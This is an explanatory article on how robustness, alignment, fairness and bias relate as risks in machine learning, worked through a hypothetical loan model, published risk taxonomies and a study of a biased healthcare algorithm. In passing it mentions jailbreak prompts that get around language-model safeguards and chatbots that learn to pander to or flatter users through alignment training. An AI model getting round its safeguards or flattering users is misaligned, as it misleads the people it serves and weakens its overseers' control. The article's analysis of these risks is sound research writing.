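# Robustness, alignment, fairness and bias as linked risks in machine learning systems

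## What robustness, alignment, fairness and bias mean

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use these programs to judge credit applications, hospitals use them to choose patients for extra care, and chatbots run on them. They can fail when conditions change (a lack of robustness), pursue something other than what people intended (misalignment), or treat people unfairly. Researchers disagree on whether these are three problems or one, partly because different groups define the terms differently.

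A model is the program that training produces. It takes an input and returns a prediction, a decision or a piece of text. The training data are the examples it learns from, and the objective is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower, such as the share of past cases predicted correctly. Deployment is the step at which people start using the model on real cases and its builders no longer choose the inputs.

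A simple loan-approval system can fail in all three ways. In this hypothetical example, a lender has records of 50,000 past loans, which list each borrower's income, job, savings and address, and whether the borrower repaid. The lender trains a model to give every applicant a score between 0 and 1, intended as the probability of repayment, and approves anyone who scores above 0.7. The training objective is accuracy in predicting repayment. All the loans date from years of low unemployment, and most of the borrowers had salaried jobs.

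### Robustness

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when inputs or conditions differ from those its builders trained and tested it on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, covers robustness to both unfamiliar inputs and "adversarial" ones, which are designed to make the system fail.

Suppose the lender opens a branch in a town where most people do seasonal work and earn nothing in some months. Among the salaried borrowers in the training data, a month without income usually came shortly before a default, so the model gives low scores to fruit pickers who have never missed a repayment. This error occurs without any attack, because the data the model now receives no longer resemble its training data. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

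Suppose a broker repeatedly submits the same application with small changes and finds that the score depends heavily on the savings balance on the day of application. He starts lending his clients 5,000 dollars for an afternoon, which raises their scores without improving their finances. Language models can be exploited in a similar way through "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, one crowd-sourced effort in 2025 collected over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 models in commercial use.

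A model can be robust to deliberate attacks but not to accidental disturbances, or the reverse. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, defines the two separately, as adversarial and natural robustness. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that a score for adversarial robustness is not necessarily a valid measure of how well a model performs under chance disturbances. That is plausible, since an attacker searches for the smallest change that flips the answer, while accidents involve no such search. There is also evidence from image recognition, where *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that the classifiers of the time lost substantial accuracy on shifts that arose in real data. Techniques that worked against artificial distortions gave little or no consistent protection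 against these shifts, and even 1,000 times more training data did not come close to closing the gap. Those classifiers are now old, but a claim that a model is robust is still of little use without specifying what it is robust against.

### Alignment

Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what the people it should serve intend. The literature has many definitions, not all of them compatible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* explains that a common definition refers to an AI's goals and values, but scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so much research uses the simpler idea of making AI behave as intended. It defines robust systems as those that continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances. Because these definitions are so close, people argue about where one problem stops and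 the other begins.

They also have to settle whose intentions count. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole as possibilities. If a lender cared only about profit, the loan model could serve the lender perfectly and still be bad for the applicants.

Misalignment can start with a badly stated objective. Suppose the lender wants to make loans that people can repay without hardship. Its files don't record hardship, so it trains the model to maximise income per loan, including late fees. Income per loan is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. The model then favours borrowers who will pay late month after month, because they bring in the most income. The model has learned its objective, but the lender specified the wrong one, a fault usually called goal misspecification.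 A similar fault can occur in chatbots. Developers commonly put a language model through alignment training, which is further training, often on human ratings, to make it behave as intended. If the ratings reward answers that users approve of, the model can learn to pander to users' opinions.

A model can also learn the wrong goal from the right objective. Suppose the aim is again to predict repayment, and each old file includes a loan officer's recommendation. The officers were good at their job, so nearly everyone they recommended repaid. A model that follows the recommendation therefore does as well in training as one that weighs the applicant's finances. Later the lender moves online, and brokers who earn a commission on every loan fill in the recommendation, but the model still follows it. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues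 a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with much the same structure. An agent in a simulated 3D world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, and during training a partner bot always took the correct route. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong route, the agent followed it too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while its score became increasingly negative. The reward had been correct throughout. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was ordinary incompetence, and it lowered the score less, because an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1.

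Shah and colleagues require only that the model's behaviour fit some other goal and that the model be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would enable it to perform the task. The model need not have desires or an internal representation of a goal. Both faults can occur in the same system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes. For example, our lender could reward fee income and also end up with a model that obeys brokers.

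By this account, goal misgeneralisation is a special kind of robustness failure, so robustness and alignment overlap by definition. It is less clear whether their remedies also overlap. In one of the simulated games that Shah and colleagues built, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained only on short episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Longer and more varied training corrected this. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a case where the usual remedy makes the problem worse. Its agent plans with one component that predicts what will happen and another that judges how good the result would be. Better predictions make the agent more competent, but if the judging component is skewed, they also make it more effective at reaching the wrong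 goal.

The loan model is misaligned only in a mild sense. Most definitions of misalignment require only that a goal be unintended or undesirable, so they cover a video game agent that hoards keys when its job is to open chests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that this is too weak for arguments that AI could take power away from humanity. Those arguments have to show more, for instance that the system treats human disempowerment as much less bad than it should.

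### Bias and fairness

Bias is a systematic skew in data, outputs or errors. Measuring it requires no moral judgment. If every score from a loan model were two points too high, the scores would be biased, but the error would not favor any applicant over another. Fairness is a standard for how people or groups ought to be treated, and a skew is unfair only if it violates such a standard.

Suppose the lender's customers belong to two groups, A and B, and most of the old loans went to group A. Many reliable people in group B keep their money in neighbourhood savings clubs, which the files do not record, so the model fails to recognise them as reliable. Deleting the column for group membership would not help much, because other columns, such as the address, can reveal it. The table shows what happens to 100 applicants from each group. The example is invented, so it can include whether refused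 applicants would have repaid, which a real lender never finds out.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 54 | 56 |
| Would repay, refused | 6 | 24 |
| Would default, approved | 6 | 4 |
| Would default, refused | 34 | 16 |

The model's decisions are right for 88 of the 100 people in group A and 72 of the 100 in group B. Its average accuracy is 80%. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any group, is 72%.

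The notation for the common fairness standards is D = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for a person who would repay, G for the group and S for the score. Pr means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that".

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

Pr(D = 1 | G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B)

The loan model passes, with 60 approvals in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to this standard. It lets a lender pick carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. And where repayment rates differ between groups, it forbids even a perfect predictor. They propose instead to compare people who would in fact repay, a standard they call equal opportunity:

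Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

In group A, 60 people would repay and the lender approves 54 of them, or 54/60 = 0.90. In group B, 80 would repay and the lender approves 56, or 56/80 = 0.70. An applicant who would repay is thus 20 percentage points less likely to get a loan in group B than in group A. The same decisions that satisfied demographic parity fail this test.

Equalised odds is stricter. It demands the same equality among people who would default as well:

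Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

Since the loan model already fails for y = 1, it fails here too.

Calibration within groups concerns the scores themselves. For every score s and each group g,

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

So among people who score 0.8, 80% should repay in group A and 80% in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that this counts as fairness because a loan officer would otherwise have a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. They also prove that calibration and balanced scores for each outcome can hold together only in special cases. A weaker version drops the final "= s" and requires only that the repayment rates at each score be equal across groups. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024)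 adds that only a perfect predictor could satisfy the full condition for every possible grouping, so somebody has to choose which groups matter. In practice no score meets the condition exactly, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures the degree of miscalibration by averaging the gaps between groups over all the scores.

Gaps like the one in the table exist in real credit data. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021) examined a dataset of FICO scores, the credit scores that lenders use in the United States, and found that Black applicants who did not default were likely to have lower scores than White applicants who did not default. A lender that applies one cut-off to everybody will therefore turn away a larger share of reliable Black applicants than of reliable White applicants. This difference can be measured, but calling it unfair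 requires the further premise that reliable people should have equal chances, which is easy to accept here and harder in other cases. The formulas cannot establish that premise or identify the cause of a gap. As Hardt and colleagues acknowledge, tests of this kind use only the joint statistics of decisions, groups and outcomes, and quite different causes can produce the same statistics.

### Hazard, harm and risk

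A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and harm is the damage people suffer when the hazard takes effect. Risk adds likelihood. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety engineering to advanced AI, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The older and fuller account comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who define risk as a "set of triplets". Each triplet answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? In symbols,

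R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. Leave out the probabilities and what remains describes the hazard. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the difference with the ocean. It is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. Safeguards can shrink a risk as far as one likes, though never to zero.

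For the lender, one triplet might be a recession, its one-in-ten chance of starting in any year, and the 2,000 seasonal workers the model would then wrongly refuse. Kaplan and Garrick advise against multiplying these numbers into an expected 200 wrongful refusals a year, because a product makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. For example, a one-in-two chance of 20 wrongful refusals and a one-in-a-hundred chance of 1,000 both give an expected ten. They instead keep the whole list of triplets, with a final entry for scenarios that nobody has thought of, and allow the damage to have several dimensions, such as lives and property. They also count awareness as a safeguard and treat risk as relative to the observer, so a lender that never breaks down its refusals by group will honestly report that it sees no risk of unfairness.

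In AI, it can be hard to decide what belongs in each column of this scheme. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says it is well established that a misspecified goal is a hazard, but raises the question of whether writers on catastrophic risk count it as one only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming. It also notes that a chatbot's habit of flattering its users could amplify bias, which would make misalignment the hazard and unfair treatment part of the harm. In the loan example, one could enter the missing savings clubs as a separate scenario, or could equally enter the recession as the scenario and record under consequences that most of the people refused come from group B.

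The choice between these entries depends on which of three views one takes of how the risks relate. The first is that they are separate risks with separate remedies. For example, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides AI safety into robustness, assurance (whether people can analyse and understand a system) and specification, with no heading for fairness. The second is that all three risks arise because a system pursues the wrong objective. *Positive Alignment* (2026) comes close to this view by listing both resistance to attack and discrimination as matters for alignment. The third is that failures of robustness and alignment cause harms, including unfairness. The views differ on several questions of fact: whether a more robust model is also fairer, whether alignment training makes language models fairer and more robust, and whether problems are missed when different researchers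 and regulators each take one risk. They also differ on whether a wrongly refused loan and a catastrophe belong on the same scale.

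## The view that these are separate risks

On the first view, the lender in the loan example has three different problems, and each needs its own test and repair. People who compile lists of AI risks usually give robustness, alignment and fairness separate headings, or leave out any that fall outside the list's purpose, though they define the categories differently.

### How published lists divide the ground

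In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, split AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET later used the same three headings, defining robustness as a guarantee that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, and specification as making its behaviour match the designer's intentions. Specification is therefore a narrow form of alignment that considers only the designer's intentions. If the lender never set out to treat groups A and B alike, a model that refuses reliable people in group B can pass under all three headings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses the term "specification". It has a section on specification and validation, which concerns defining a system's purpose, and another on verification, which concerns whether the system works as specified.

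*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presents four problems as ready for research. Robustness means withstanding attackers, unusual situations and rare extreme events. Monitoring means detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour. Alignment means building models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify. External safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers in how people handle these systems, such as cyberattacks. Fairness is not on the list, possibly because the paper emphasises long-term dangers, rare events and problems that could worsen as systems become more capable. Unfair lending, for example, is not rare and already occurs with current models.

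HELM, a language model benchmark released by Stanford University researchers in 2022, gives separate scores for robustness, fairness and bias, but none for alignment. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in January 2023, lists characteristics of a trustworthy system instead of risks. Validity and reliability are one characteristic, security and resilience are another, and the management of harmful bias is another, but alignment is not on the list. Under this framework, the loan model that optimizes for late fees would probably count as a failure of validity, because fee income is a poor measure of what the lender wanted.

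IBM's *AI risk atlas*, a public catalogue for companies that use AI, has separate dimensions for robustness, value alignment and fairness. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues explain in *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) that the catalogue sorts risks first by where they originate and then by dimension. A risk can originate in the input, during inference (when the model is working on a request), in the output, or outside the technology. Data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, falls under robustness, toxic output under value alignment, and decision bias under fairness.

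Some of IBM's placements are surprising. It puts hallucination, in which a language model makes things up, under robustness, although models also hallucinate in ordinary conditions. It puts unrepresentative data under accuracy and data bias under fairness, but the lender's records, with hardly any seasonal workers, could go under either.

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, sort risks by how an auditor would test them. Their firm, Eticas, has experience with more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors. The current version of its taxonomy has 10 categories and 70 active subcategories. Eticas splits a subcategory if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges subcategories if auditors would always test them together.

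This taxonomy has separate categories for bias and fairness, for reliability, and for security and misuse. Robustness falls under two of them, because accidental failures belong to reliability and deliberate attacks to security and misuse. Alignment has no category of its own, but reliability includes "alignment with expected behavior" and the question of whether a proxy captures what it is supposed to measure.

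The largest of these efforts is a list of lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a project based at MIT and the University of Queensland, extract risks from other people's classifications and update the collection as new ones appear. The version of March 2026 holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Four of the subdomains cover the risks at issue here:

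- 1.1, unfair discrimination and misrepresentation: "Unequal treatment of individuals or groups by AI"
- 1.3, unequal performance across groups: AI that works better or worse for people "dependent on group membership"
- 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals: "AI systems that act in conflict with ethical standards or human goals or values"
- 7.3, lack of capability or robustness: AI that does not work "reliably or effectively under varying conditions"

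Unfairness is in the first domain, on discrimination and toxicity, and the other two risks are in the last, on system safety, failures and limitations. This is partly because Slattery and colleagues began with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks in which discrimination was already one of six areas. When they tried to sort their collection of risks into it, failures of system safety were among the most common ones that didn't fit, so they added a domain for them. They acknowledge that a starting framework affects how risks are seen. A different framework might have put unequal performance next to lack of robustness, which it resembles.

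The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review, has changed how it groups risks between editions. The first edition (Bengio, 2025) put reliability issues, bias and loss of control together as risks from malfunctions, separate from malicious use and from systemic risks such as job losses. It gave bias its own section of about eight pages, twice the length of the section on reliability. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response, describes the malfunctions as risks that can lead to "unintended harm".

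The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers two malfunctions, reliability challenges and loss of control, and has no section on bias. A footnote explains that the scope is narrower than in 2025, when the report also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The new edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and aims to complement assessments of broader concerns, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel. Omitting bias for reasons of scope does not imply that it is no longer considered a malfunction. The background chapter still covers part of the subject, noting that current systems perform unequally across languages and do worse in those that are less common in their training data.

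The table shows the nearest heading in each list.

| Classification | What it sorts | Robustness | Alignment | Fairness and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2018) and CSET | Problems in AI safety | Robustness | Specification | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) | Research problems | Robustness | Alignment | None |
| HELM (2022) | Scores for language models | Robustness | None | Fairness; bias |
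| NIST (2023) | Characteristics of trustworthy systems | Valid and reliable; secure and resilient | None | Harmful bias managed |
| IBM | Risks, by origin and then dimension | Robustness | Value alignment | Fairness |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues (2026) | Risks, by how auditors test them | Reliability; security and misuse | Partly within reliability | Bias and fairness |
| Slattery and colleagues (2026 version) | Hazards and harms, by domain | 7.3 | 7.1 | 1.1; 1.3 |
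| Bengio (2025) | Risks of general-purpose AI | Reliability issues | Loss of control | Bias |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Reliability challenges | Loss of control | None |

Every list in the table that covers fairness separates it from robustness and alignment, but the lists give weaker support for separating robustness from alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. They call this a competent error and treat it as a robustness problem. It is close to what other researchers call goal misgeneralisation, which Slattery and colleagues mention under misalignment (entry 7.1). Galdon Clavell and colleagues avoid drawing a boundary between the two by putting part of alignment inside reliability.

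Even that support is limited. The lists agree partly because their compilers draw on one another's work. Bagehorn and colleagues link IBM's atlas to the NIST and MIT lists, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues map theirs to 18 other frameworks. Omissions are also weak evidence. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework covers only 8 of their 24 subdomains, so a safety list may leave out fairness simply because it covers few risks.

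### The case for keeping them apart

The better argument for separation is that each failure can occur without the others. In the invented figures for the loan model, the lender approves 90% of reliable applicants in group A and 70% in group B. If both percentages stay the same in a recession, the model is robust but still fails the equal-opportunity standard by 20 points. The lender needs information about group B's savings clubs, which records from past recessions would not supply.

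Suppose another lender approves 85% of reliable applicants in both groups, and a recession cuts both figures to 60%. Its model meets the equal-opportunity standard before and after, but it is not robust. This lender does need records from past recessions. A model trained to maximize late fees could do so equally well in both groups and in any economy. It would be even-handed, robust and misaligned, and extra data would not help until the lender changed the objective. A single overall safety score could be the same for all these lenders, and none of them could tell from it what to change.

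Real failures can also involve only one of these risks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Comparing the systems' error rates for men and women beforehand would not have revealed this danger.

Testing for these risks also takes different kinds of work. Galdon Clavell and colleagues divide even fairness into separate audits. Checking whether groups get different outcomes takes statistics and demographic data. Checking whether a chatbot demeans a group requires reading its output closely and consulting the people it describes. Detecting bias that builds up through feedback takes long-term monitoring. They also separate attacks from accidents, because threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) is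 a different discipline from quality assurance. A team responsible for all these risks would still have to do each job separately, probably with different specialists.

Results from different tests are also hard to put on a common scale. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show this with an example about leaks of personal data. A language model can repeat an email address that someone gave it earlier in the conversation, or recite one that it memorised in training. The firm assigns its highest severity to the first kind of leak at a rate of 60%, but to the second at only 30%, because a user who typed in the address is somewhat aware of the exposure, while nobody in the conversation may know that the training data contained it. If the same percentage means different things for two versions of one privacy risk, a percentage shared by robustness and fairness would be even harder to interpret.

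The same example shows how an average can hide a failure. The firm used published results from tests in which an early version of GPT-4 was given email addresses in its input and then asked for them. With no examples of a model disclosing an address, it disclosed none. After one such example it disclosed them in 51% of trials, and after three examples in 84%. The average of 45% hides what a company would most need to know, that the safeguard held against a plain request but often failed after a single example. The firm therefore grades by the worst result. An average across robustness, alignment and fairness could hide a failure in the same way if, for instance, a good score on attacks offset a bad one on group B.

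This is informative about auditing practice, but it comes from a firm that sells audits, and the firm describes its severity thresholds as a first attempt. The firm has run its full procedure only on parts of privacy and of bias and fairness, so it has not yet shown that the method works as well for reliability or security.

Separate tools and legal duties already exist for these risks. According to Bagehorn and colleagues, IBM's researchers had developed open-source toolkits for fairness, explainability, adversarial robustness, privacy and uncertainty before generative AI became widespread. A company with a biased hiring model could use the fairness toolkit without first defining alignment. The law makes similar divisions. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers bias in its article on data governance and robustness in another article, alongside accuracy and cybersecurity. These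 divisions make it convenient to treat the risks separately, but they don't show that fixing one leaves the others unchanged.

Putting each scenario in a single category also avoids double counting. In the earlier scenario, a recession leads the model to wrongly refuse 2,000 seasonal workers. If 1,400 of them belong to group B, an analyst who records 2,000 refusals under robustness and 1,400 under fairness, and adds them, gets 3,400 wrongful refusals when only 2,000 people were refused. The same holds for a catalogue of risks. Slattery and colleagues found enough information to place 1,506 of their 1,725 risks in a domain, and because each of these is in only one domain, the domain totals add up to 1,506.

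### Events that fit several headings

The main objection to separation is that the same errors can fall under several risks, as the counting example shows. The 2,000 refusals are a robustness failure because the model failed when the economy changed. They are also a fairness problem if the standard is equal opportunity and they lower the approval rate among reliable applicants more in group B than in group A. If the lender wanted to serve everyone who could repay, they also go against its intentions. The Repository could classify them as lack of robustness (7.3), unequal performance (1.3) or conflict with human goals (7.1). An analyst who chose 7.3 would record the correct total but overlook that 1,400 of the people refused were in group B.

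The compilers know that some risks fit more than one category. IBM's atlas has a "multi-category" group, which includes jailbreaking. Galdon Clavell and colleagues have one subcategory for systems that produce worse outcomes for protected groups. They match it to both 1.1 and 1.3 in the Repository, which lists these as two separate risks, but they don't claim that it is identical to either.

Slattery and colleagues reply that their domains are not mutually exclusive and that many risks span several. They code each of these risks to the most relevant domain. Disinformation written by AI, for example, could go under misinformation or malicious actors. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who asked experts to rate the same 24 subdomains, say that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous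 capabilities. On this account, placing a risk in one category does not imply that the categories are unrelated.

That is a good defence of a catalogue, but it is less help to someone who wants to manage the risks separately. Somebody has to decide which category is most relevant. In the Repository, a single reviewer coded each risk, with team discussion where relevant, and followed the source document's wording as closely as possible instead of interpreting it. If one document described the lender's failure as poor performance in a recession and another as poor performance for group B, the same failure would probably end up in two distant domains. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally tested whether independent users would sort risks the same way.

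They also acknowledge that the Repository does not capture how risks interact. For anyone managing the risks separately, these interactions are the most important thing to know about. If retraining the loan model on recession data also narrowed the gap between groups A and B, the lender could avoid a second project. If retraining widened the gap, a robustness team working alone would worsen the lender's fairness problem and might never find out. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report a related difficulty in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. Differences in terminology and organisational silos keep people who protect users of online platforms and people who work on responsible AI from sharing tools and insights.

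Separate headings can also lead people to leave out a relevant risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate how an auditor would choose categories with a tool for screening job applicants, for which they list bias and fairness, privacy, governance and transparency. They include reliability only in their next example, a self-driving car. Yet a screening tool can face distribution shift as easily as a loan model can, for instance when an employer starts recruiting in a new country. An auditor who followed that selection might find a gap between groups only after it had appeared, and would have no test planned for the change in applicants that caused it.

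Galdon Clavell and colleagues handle such cases by separating a risk, such as worse outcomes for a protected group, from how it appears and from its causes, such as unrepresentative training data. They complain that many catalogues list all of these side by side, which leaves an evaluator unsure what to measure and what to repair. Under their scheme, the analyst would enter the refusals in group B once, as an unfair outcome, and record the lender's one-sided data as a cause. This prevents double counting without hiding the connection. But it also means the risks are no longer simply separate, and it is closer to the view that unfairness is a harm and the other two are causes.

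Entry 7.1 of the Repository poses another problem for the view that these risks are separate. It covers systems that conflict with ethical standards or with human goals or values, especially those of designers or users. Read literally, that includes a model that discriminates, since discrimination violates an ethical standard, and a model that turns away fruit pickers whom the lender wanted to serve. Only the reviewers' judgement of what is most relevant keeps the entry from covering the other three.

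## The view that all three come from pursuing the wrong objective

Read broadly, entry 7.1 amounts to the view that all three risks arise because the system pursues something other than what people wanted. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) brought this view to a wide audience. Its examples of the same problem include both biased risk scores in criminal courts and a game-playing agent that collected points instead of finishing a boat race. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also counts biased algorithms in policing, healthcare, mortgage lending and employment as real cases of value misalignment.

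### The argument step by step

1. People want some outcome X, such as loans that borrowers can repay without hardship.
2. X is hard to measure, so builders train the system on a proxy that usually rises and falls with X.
3. Training favours whatever raises the proxy. As long as the proxy and X agree, the system appears to pursue X.
4. Eventually the system meets cases where the two differ, and there it follows the proxy.

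People name the failure according to how the proxy differs from X. They call it misbehaviour if the system can raise the proxy without achieving X, as when the loan model favours borrowers who pay late. They call it a lack of robustness if the proxy matched X only under training conditions, as the loan officers' recommendations did before brokers began filling them in. They call it unfairness if the proxy matches X less well for some people than for others, as the lender's files do for members of savings clubs.

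Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, work out the part of this argument that concerns fairness. They borrow from the social sciences the idea of a construct, something that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers have to infer a construct from things they can observe, and the inference rests on assumptions that may be false. To show how errors enter, Jacobs and Wallach begin with height, which is much easier to measure. Each measurement ĥₙ is the true height h plus an error εₙ:

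ĥₙ = h + εₙ

A good ruler's errors scatter around zero, so they cancel out over many measurements. The errors in heights reported on dating websites don't cancel out, because men and women both exaggerate. Men do it more often and by more, so using these profiles to compare the sexes would overstate the difference in height, no matter how many profiles were collected.

Jacobs and Wallach do not extend the equation to robustness or alignment, but it extends easily to both. Let the proxy equal X plus an error. If the error differs between groups, the result is unfairness. If the error changes with conditions, the system fails in new ones. And if the system's own actions can increase the error, training it to raise the proxy may teach it to increase the error instead of X.

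They propose checking two properties of a measure before relying on it. The first is reliability, meaning that the measure gives similar results when the thing being measured has not changed. One statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system had a similar fault. It added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period, so someone who received 1,000 pounds on 30 March and another 1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn 2,000 a month and lose benefits. With a different starting date, the same wages could have counted as 1,000. The second property is validity, meaning that the measure captures what it is meant to capture. Income alone, for example, understates the socioeconomic status of an artist who earns little but has a large fortune.

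A measure can agree with others of the same kind and still be wrong. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools based on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and include false arrests. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same checks outside fairness, to language models that grade the output of other models. Still, Jacobs and Wallach claim only that many fairness harms come directly from mismatches between a concept and its measure, not that all three risks do.

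### Predicting cost in place of need

The best evidence for this view comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

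Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm computed each score from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th.

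The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest care needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Clinical measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

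The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs in the following year were 35,541 dollars for Black patients and 34,059 for White patients. With C for cost, H for the number of chronic conditions, R for the score and E for the average, the findings were roughly these:

E(C | R = r, Black) ≈ E(C | R = r, White)

E(H | R = r, Black) > E(H | R = r, White)

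An auditor who checked calibration against costs would therefore have found little bias. The two results differ because Black patients cost 1,801 dollars a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of cost had to understate Black patients' illness relative to White patients'. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distance, discrimination and distrust of doctors still kept Black patients from care.

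They then trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, again without race, and changed only the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
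| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending. The effect on enrolment would probably have been similar. Doctors made the final decisions for many patients, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. In simulations that filled the same number of places, the share was 17.2% when patients were chosen by predicted cost and 29.2% when they were chosen by predicted chronic conditions.

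The study's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile, comes from a simulation rather than from a new label. The researchers swapped healthier White patients just above that threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The figure indicates how large the disparity was.

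The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the label to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Because the sample, inputs and training method stayed the same, this is close to a direct test of whether the objective caused the unfairness.

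The objective was not the only cause, however. If Black and White patients had received the same care for the same illnesses, cost would have been a much less harmful proxy. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because doctors can record illnesses only in patients they see. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year, against 4.94 for White patients), so the count may understate how ill they were. But the clinical measurements make it unlikely that record-keeping produced the gap.

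### Models that pass the same test and behave differently

Models can also fail when the label is right. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. These models can still differ in ways the test does not measure, and nothing in the process favours the one people would want.

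Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Suppose the early data show growth of 0.3 a day. A disease with β = 0.5 and D = 5 would fit, since 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. So would one with β = 0.35 and D = 20, since 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.3. But under the standard equations, the five-day disease peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once, and the twenty-day disease with about 58%. D'Amour and colleagues found forecasts that fitted the early data identically and predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast that the computer returned depended on the value of D from which it happened to start its search.

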